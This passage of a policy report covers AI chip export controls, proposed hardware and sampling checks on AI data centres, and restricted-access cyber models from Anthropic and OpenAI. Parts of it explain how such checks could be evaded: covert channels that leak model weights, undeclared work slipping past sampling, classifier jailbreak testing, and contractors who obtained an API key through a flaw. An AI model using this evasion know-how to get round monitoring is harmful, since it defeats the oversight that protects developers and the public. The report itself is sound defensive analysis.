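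BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the buyer 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or consulate. If a buyer had diverted one chip in ten, a request for 30 would include at least one diverted chip about 96 per cent of the time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a small number of requests would not disrupt them much. BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, which it does not have, and embassy staff who could spot a fake.

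A trusted server can also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a request. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. Nvidia is developing a version of this check. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, and a smuggler who gained control of a trusted server could falsify the result.

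Location checks could help show that G42's chips are still in Abu Dhabi. They would do little for H200s sold to buyers in China, because those chips are supposed to be there and their location does not show whether a barred user has remote access to them. Measurements built into chips and networks might eventually provide more evidence of how chips are used.

BIS also lacks the staff and technology to do much of this itself. Avellar and Grunewald would give most of the work to exporters and accredited auditors, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

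### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has made public more than is usual about how a seller checks a customer. Much of the newspaper coverage is allegation. The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed fewer facts in a joint statement in mid-November 2026, which FinanzNachrichten's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* summarises.

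The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing signs that chips might have been diverted. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that the departments have not disclosed any charges. They also have not said what the inspection found.

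The order of events suggests Nvidia stopped selling because the government had asked questions, although it may have had its own doubts by then. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If the report is right and Nvidia had no permission, a ban on one company did not stop sales to another in the same group. If Nvidia is right, the department approved chips for a group that its own agents had been investigating.

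The ownership of Megaspeed is also in dispute. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, while Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Ownership matters because, as the lawyer Scott Wise explains, the licence requirement has depended since November 2023 on where a buyer is headquartered, regardless of where it operates. A supplier can research a buyer's parent company before a sale, and an unexplained change of owner would be a good reason to pause the sale and ask about it.

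IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* relays a report that Nvidia's sales staff suggested Alibaba rent computing power through Megaspeed after the export controls began. If the report is true, Nvidia knew which Chinese company would use the chips, though the arrangement might still have been legal because the controls did not clearly cover renting at the time. According to press reports, Alice Huang's business network made at least $7.5 billion in sales to Chinese companies, but no investigator has confirmed that figure.

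Singaporean police found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024': US Shares Megaspeed Timeline*. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information that understated her involvement, and their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The company denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025. Claims that she spied for China remain unproven.

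### Arguments over selling

Supporters of both arrangements say that selling chips gives America influence. Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden administration's broader export rules, arguing that they would push allies towards Chinese suppliers (The National, 2026). The evidence for this view is stronger in the UAE than in China. G42 accepted restrictions and promised to monitor its clusters, and the Emirati ambassador says that his country is "not hedging" between America and its rivals. He has an interest in saying so, but a country that has built its largest data centres around American chips would find it hard to switch sides.

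Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also argues that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, Huawei and other domestic chipmakers will have less reason, and less money, to catch up. The evidence so far does not support this. James reports that domestic chips have captured the Chinese market, and Beijing's import licences help them keep it. The 25 per cent fee has presumably raised little because there have been so few sales.

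Critics doubt that the excluded users will stay excluded. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The National that it was hard to see how the Commerce Department could approve sales to companies with ties to Chinese security services while American companies were short of compute. The sales could help those services even if every buyer kept its promises. Suppose Chinese factories make 450,000 chips a year as powerful as the H200, and commercial companies buy 400,000 of them and military users buy 50,000. If the companies import 100,000 H200s and order that many fewer domestic chips, military users could buy 150,000 domestic chips without using any H200s or making any buyer's certificate false.

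This depends on commercial companies cutting their orders for domestic chips, as does the argument that H200 sales will hold back Huawei. If orders fall, Chinese chipmakers can produce less, as the administration hopes, or sell to someone else, as its critics fear. But if Chinese AI companies are so short of compute that they will take every chip they can get, imports won't reduce domestic orders and will give those companies more capacity to train models, which the terms of sale allow.

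## Proposed technical checks on how AI chips are used

An overseer that can confirm a chip's location must still rely on the owner to say what the chip is doing. A developer could show how it uses its chips by handing over its code, data and models, but few would give their most valuable property to a competing cloud provider or a foreign government. Since 2023, researchers have been designing checks that avoid full disclosure. In most of them, the developer describes its work in a sealed form and the overseer tests a random part of it.

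Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four claims that an overseer would need to confirm:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The developer did no other large-scale work in the data centres the overseer knows about.
- It has no large data centres that the overseer does not know about.

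A developer that wants to cheat will do so on the claim the overseer checks least well, so the scheme is only as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues wrote about agreements between states, but a cloud company or licensing agency would need to confirm the same claims about a customer.

### Counting the chips

Every other check depends on a register of chips, because an inspector can't test a chip that isn't listed. For new chips, the register could start at the factory, since production is concentrated in a few companies. An overseer could then check random samples of chips against the register, much as Avellar and Grunewald proposed for exported chips.

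Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch matched 15 per cent of all the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only for large sites.

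Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the part of any monitoring scheme that fails first. Inspectors can monitor a known data centre of any size or cut its power, but small sites look like ordinary buildings, and inspectors must search more buildings as the sites shrink.

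This is a bigger problem for a treaty between rival states than for oversight of an American developer that rents most of its compute, because its suppliers keep records of what they provide.

### Declaring work without revealing it

For each large job, the developer would declare the model's weights, the training data, the code and some intermediate results. It could keep these files and send the overseer only a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so once the developer has sent the hash, it can't replace the file with a more innocent-looking one without creating a mismatch.

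When the overseer checks a record, the developer has to produce the file that matches the hash in a place both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" for this purpose. The overseer supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the results, and the developer controls what information leaves the cluster so that little more than a pass or fail result gets out.

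Some recent AI chips offer a partial substitute called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

### Recording traffic at the edge of a cluster

A hash shows that a record has not changed since the developer sent it, but the record could have been false from the start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes routing all traffic in and out of a data centre through a "Secure Gateway Device", which would tie the records to what actually passed through the cables.

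The device would first overwrite the settings in each data packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, with random numbers that both sides helped to generate. Otherwise, a developer could use those settings to send hidden messages. The device would also hold packets for about 10 milliseconds and release them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carried almost no information.

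Next, the device would hash the packets' contents and send only the hash to the overseer. A passive splitter in the optical cable would give the developer a copy of everything the overseer received, so the developer could confirm that no other data had left. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

The developer would store the customer requests and the model's answers. The overseer would later choose hashes of this data at random, and the developer would have to supply the requests and answers that produced them. A secure facility would re-run the model on the requests and check that the new answers produced the same hashes. If enough samples matched, the overseer could conclude that the cluster had been doing its declared work and had little spare capacity.

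Using deliberately wasteful assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes of storage. Hard drives of that capacity would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with that many chips. They expect that a few engineers could build a small demonstration device in a few months with cheap parts.

Nobody has built the device yet. The paper's only speed measurement comes from a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The paper argues that the gap is small in practice because commercial network equipment already does each of the device's jobs at such speeds. That makes the design plausible but doesn't show that the parts can be combined securely, and the paper calls for specialists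 to try to break it.

The device would also leave some room for hidden messages in the model's answers. Re-running a model does not always give exactly the same output, so the overseer has to tolerate small differences, which a developer could exploit. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

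The design works better for clusters that serve customers than for research clusters, because it controls only what crosses the boundary. A team secretly testing a new training method might need to send out only one number, such as the resulting model's score. Cankaya and colleagues accept that other methods would be needed to catch hidden work that sends out very little.

### Re-running a random sample

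*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an influential scheme for checking AI training by sampling. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

An inspector would then pick a chip at random and read its hashes. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains them, and the two sides would re-run parts of the training under secure conditions, since re-running all of it would take as much compute as the original.

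Checking a random sample of records can be enough because a developer can't know in advance which ones the overseer will choose. If 1 per cent of the records of declared work are false, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The overseer therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the developer.

| Share of declared work that is false | Random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it |
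|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed is the same for a developer with a hundred thousand records as for one with a hundred billion, so the share of records that must be checked falls as developers grow. Using the same formula, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of records are false.

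The result depends on what counts as a record. If the false 1 per cent of compute were a single huge training run, listed as one job among a million small ones, a random sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. The overseer should therefore sample equal units of compute, such as chip-hours, and ask which job each one belonged to.

The chance of catching a developer also depends on how reliable the re-runs are. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of its records and re-runs exposed only half of the false records tested, 300 checks would catch it 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. If re-runs instead exposed every false record but also failed 1 per cent of honest ones because of rounding differences between machines, an honest developer would fail about three of the 300 checks, and the dishonest one about six. An honest developer would fail six or more about one time in twelve,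 so six failures would not prove falsification.

One per cent may also be too much to overlook. For a developer with a million H100s, that is 10,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for a very large training run.

Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. For the whole world, he assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which would require 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors each examining 1,000 chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021. With Epoch's newer count of 20.2 million chips and the same assumed speed, about 470 inspectors would be needed, which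 would still be a small agency.

### What sampling leaves out

A developer can pass every check on its declarations by leaving the forbidden work out of them. The table above applies only to false entries in the declared list, and sampling more entries does not help detect a job that was left off it.

If the work ran on known chips, an overseer might notice that the declared jobs do not account for all of the chips' time or electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well power readings alone could reveal hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an overseer with only these readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings set no useful limit. When the overseer could also re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent under the paper's strictest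 conditions, which is still equivalent to 5,900 chips in a cluster of 100,000.

Power readings seem to be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a GPU drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training a model and running one. He fitted a statistical monitor only to recordings of permitted work, in this case idling and running models, and it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training periods. But the recordings have to cover every kind of permitted work. When he left out the idle periods, the monitor flagged 99.97 per cent of them.

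Operators can also disguise workloads, and laboratory tests can cover only the disguises that researchers think of. Kimpson's method might still help enforce a rule that certain chips be used only to serve customers. It would help little in a research cluster, where training is normal.

None of these checks can show the purpose of honestly declared work. By re-running a job, an overseer can confirm that the developer trained a certain model on certain data with certain code, and could then test the model or search the data for anything prohibited. Baker and colleagues therefore think their methods could enforce a limit on training compute, or a rule that a developer must test models for dangerous abilities before wide release. The same methods could not enforce a rule that chips may be used only for safety research, because re-running an experiment does not show whether it was safety research.

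Technical checks that covered only the donated chips would also not stop a developer from moving its own chips from safety research to other work. Checks on all of a developer's chips would let an overseer enforce a minimum level of safety compute, but only after the two sides had agreed on which jobs count as safety work.

### Limiting how fast chips can communicate

An overseer could instead restrict the equipment so that it can't do the forbidden work well, without looking at what the developer runs. Limiting the speed of links between chips would slow large training runs far more than it would slow service to customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists limits of this kind as an option, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them.

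An inspector could slow training across groups of chips, while still letting them answer users, by limiting the bandwidth between the groups. Suppose two groups are training a model with 100 billion parameters and have to exchange a two-byte update for every parameter after each step. Each exchange is 1,600 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second, so 100,000 steps would need about 19 days of communication. At 1 gigabit a second, the same exchanges would take about five years. The slower link could still carry about 1,250 answers of 500 tokens every second, using the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume.

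The main advantage of this check for developers is that it reveals nothing about their code or data. The overseer only has to make sure that nobody adds a faster cable, although Shavit left open how an inspector could later verify the chips' past connections.

Bandwidth limits may not stay effective, because researchers are getting better at training models across slow links. They also don't restrict experiments small enough to fit inside one group of chips.

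### Building the checks into the chips

In 2024, James Petrie and colleagues proposed putting the checks next to the chip, in what they called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Their early version was a tamper-proof server that would refuse to run work that broke agreed rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a later version, in which a sealed box holds the AI chip and a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer.

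*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the proposal in a three-part series for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers new chips with the supervisor built in, devices that engineers could add to existing chips, and an adapted version of the card that connects a chip to the network. According to Baker and colleagues, this last option is closer to recording the traffic between chips than to locking them.

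Unlike sampling, a working FlexHEG that recorded everything the chip computed could let the developer prove that a certain operation, such as a training run above a limit, had not taken place.

Progress since 2024 has been mostly theoretical. *Toward a Global Regime* still called the devices "conceptual" in June 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated checks that use them as "requires R&D", the same rating it gave to cryptographic proofs of training. Engineers are working on some of the parts, including tamper-proof enclosures.

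*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing two simpler mechanisms at the same time. The first is offline licensing, under which a chip would stop working properly unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. The second is a bandwidth limit built into the hardware, which would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips.

The security features in today's chips are a weak starting point for these checks. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

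One argument for separate devices is that suppliers could design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. But the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips, and providing one for every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices.

### Which methods exist

Most of these methods exist only as designs, and the rest were built for other purposes or have been tested only on a small scale. The entries rely mainly on estimates by the researchers who proposed or reviewed each method.

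| Method | State in late 2026 | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Both possible now, but no complete register | Roughly 230 to 470 inspectors worldwide, on Shavit's assumptions |
| Sealed declarations | Hashing is routine, and confidential tests have had a pilot | A secure facility that both sides trust |
| Recording traffic at the edge | Design and software simulation | A few engineers for a few months to build a demonstration |
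| Re-running samples | Research protocols | Repeatable results and better tests for faked records |
| Power sensors | Laboratory measurements | Up to one sensor per chip, or fewer for rougher results |
| Bandwidth limits | Design | Control over the cluster's cables and network equipment |
| FlexHEGs | Design | New or adapted hardware, and years of attempts to break it |
| On-chip security features | On sale, but probably possible to defeat | Replacement of chips whose flaws can't be fixed |
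| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Legal protection and regular contact with staff |

The estimate that FlexHEGs would take years is a judgement based on the record of other security hardware. A few months would be enough to demonstrate a traffic recorder on a handful of servers, but building one that could withstand a government's hackers would take much longer.

### From large training runs to research

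Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checks on states. They describe six layers: on-chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could confirm all four claims on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. They were able to outline a plausible answer to every weakness they found, but they expect the technical layers to remain easy to get around until substantial research has been done.

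Their optimism applies to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers the harder task of confirming that nobody is doing prohibited research. He cites a study that found about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent language models, were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

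Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, so a developer that wants to use one has to test it at a larger scale, which is easier to detect. An overseer might miss the small experiments that produced a technique but still detect the larger tests needed before it can be used.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, only five of which check how declared chips are used. One of the five would restrict chips to running approved models. Most of the rest concern people and organisations, such as whistleblowers, search warrants, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. He also suggests having an AI system screen a company's code and report only possible violations, so that no outsider would read the rest. An overseer would then need to know that the AI had screened all the code and had not been manipulated.

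Methods that rely on people will become less effective if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know about it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and any of them could have reported a serious breach. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers, but the AI systems are also much easier to copy and hide.

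### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Checks must find a breach while there is still time to act on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this with a model of two countries that agree to pause developing more capable AI. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and both keep adding computing power during the pause, each doubling its total every six months.

If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it could do the same research on more chips. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the breach and resume its own development.

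Deterrence in the model works like the compliance condition for withdrawing access. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides keep a pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaches the pause and the other side does not respond, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and both race. An unanswered breach therefore gains the country 0.7, but getting caught lowers its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. It will comply if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

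As the available time shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | How long the pause can hold |
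|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his main example the leader would still reach the final level of AI first. The general finding is more reliable, that cheaper checks make an agreement last longer but not indefinitely while compute keeps growing. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement in the example would fail well before the end of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

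A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a modest standard. It is enough to deter a government that makes the same calculation as Gan, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

### Inspectors now or devices later

An overseer that can't wait for the devices can ask for more access instead. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. An inspector can walk through a data centre, choose a server and ask an engineer what it is running without any new hardware. Unlike sensors, evaluators working inside a company can also look into the purpose of an experiment, as METR's staff could at Anthropic.

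Developers object that such access puts their secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues take the objection seriously because a full declaration of a developer's work would include its model weights and methods, which a rival could use immediately. The number of chips a developer owns is much less sensitive, and a cloud provider already has much of that information. An overseer could therefore ask for chip counts first and leave checks on the contents of jobs to a trusted cluster.

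They also object that a device attached to every server could let in spies or saboteurs. Some network taps work only if the developer leaves the traffic between its chips unencrypted or shares the key. To reduce these risks, both sides could publish the design, examine randomly chosen devices and keep all the devices off the internet. Shavit suggests taking sampled servers to a neutral site, with the storage removed, so that no inspector has to enter the data centre.

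Even a well-designed hash can reveal the text it is meant to hide. If the gateway hashed each token separately, the overseer could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and use the results to read the answers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together. The fix is simple, but flaws like this are why developers will want to attack these systems themselves before they agree to them.

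Developers have more reason to fear a device that can switch off their chips than one that only records their use, because whoever controlled the licences could switch off a company's or a country's chips for reasons unrelated to the agreement. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Another is to let the overseer see licence requests but not refuse them, which would give it evidence but leave enforcement to contracts and courts.

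An overseer can use inspectors or devices only if the owner of the chips allows it. The United States would need Beijing's consent to attach a recorder to H200s in China, as it does now to send inspectors there. An overseer with something to offer, such as the next delivery of chips or the renewal of a lease, could make access a condition of the deal. The contract could require inspections from the start and let the developer replace some of them with a device once independent specialists had tried and failed to break it. This would give the developer a reason to help pay for research on the device.

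## Frontier AI models limited to approved users and refused to rivals

An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can see customers' requests without an inspector or sealed device. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI relied on this arrangement to reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved users. They also tried to stop competitors from using their models to build rival ones.

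### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software.

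Anthropic chose these members itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries, chosen mainly for how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

A week later Anthropic released one new model under two names. The public got Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Members of the restricted programme got Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public version.

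The two models are the same underneath, so anyone who gets past the classifiers has roughly what an approved user has. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards generally) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

In October Anthropic replaced invitations with an application process, the Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the top one.

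| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing tools that exploit flaws | The same for critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main proof | Identity check and a description of the work | Also evidence of expertise, such as certified testers or published research | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
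| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approved members may use the model only on their own systems and for their own independent research into flaws. A security firm using the model for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it lists serving customers without approval as grounds for removal.

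Anthropic enforces some of these rules automatically. If an organisation using the Red Team tier through Anthropic's developer platform exceeds 75 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Counting accounts doesn't require monitoring what users do, just as a cloud company can bill for chip-hours without knowing what the chips are used for.

Anthropic has not published current membership figures. By June it had admitted about 200 organisations, and later programmes have given more users a way to gain access. The difference between restricted and public models has also narrowed. In test results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, the public model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on a test of hacking scenarios with its safeguards switched off, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now mainly restricts who can use a model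 without some of its safeguards.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI initially admitted more users than Anthropic and asked them fewer questions. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations more permissive models. In April it added higher tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. TestingCatalog reported that the expanded programme would include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations Anthropic was admitting.

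In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber. Days earlier, it had said it was delaying its flagship model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities the model had shown in safety tests (both reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that repairs work. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised attacks and controlled research into new flaws, and only businesses can apply for it.

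Under rules OpenAI published in late November, ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards. An organisation needs Red approval to use Astra with reduced refusals, and a Blue user inside such an organisation no longer qualifies for them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and requests to it must come from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for customers.

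An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet the new security requirements or lose access. Missing that deadline is the only fixed ground for removal in the rules for individuals. OpenAI requires members to accept a policy against cyber abuse, but does not explain on its help pages how it would investigate a member or who would decide. The pages also give no membership figures.

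Enrolling in Daybreak does not exempt a customer from OpenAI's normal data retention. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It relies on them together with the safeguards that remain on the models.

### What the provider learns from the requests

The text of a request does not show whether the target's owner has agreed, which is the most important fact in security work. A bank's red team and a thief with a stolen password might send the same request to break into the bank's payment system. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test beforehand, but it relies solely on the applicant's statement.

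Attackers can also split a campaign into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable, for 30 days. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), the stronger reason to keep it is that someone could take over a customer's account and use the model against the customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by examining requests together.

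But some of the customers who most want privacy are exempt. Members that already had permission to leave no data with Anthropic can join the programme on the same terms for internal use. Anthropic plans a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would run automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Because the customer would hold any evidence of its own misuse, Anthropic would need assurance that nobody had edited the records before the checks ran. The hashes used in proposed checks on AI clusters could provide that assurance.

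The first evidence on misuse is fairly encouraging. In September, Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used models weaker than Fable or Mythos. Attackers might choose models with fewer safeguards, though, and Anthropic could count only the operations it noticed.

### Contractors who got hold of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already missed one misuse of Mythos Preview for some time. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password that software uses to reach a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors used several models for things outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including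 about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip. It cut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic relied on someone else to find the breach, even though the contractors were using its own model on a platform it controlled.

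The same risk report revealed a much longer failure on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons and stopped the platforms from recording what the filters would have caught. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but many of the companies could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

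When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

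That result is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous material reliably, since staff read fewer than a hundred conversations themselves. The search was also possible only because the raw conversations still existed, which they would not have for a customer with no data retention. Anthropic concluded that other failures it didn't know about were now more likely. It also corrected its February risk report, which had ignored these platforms, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed then from very low to low.

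Several weeks is a long time for an overseer who relies on the threat of withdrawing access. In that time, someone with a stolen key could use it to find flaws in other companies' software and keep the results after losing access.

### Bans on building a competing model

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. The ban mainly targets distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The provider sees only the questions and answers, so a customer who asks for 10,000 worked solutions to mathematical problems could be writing a textbook, testing the model or training a rival.

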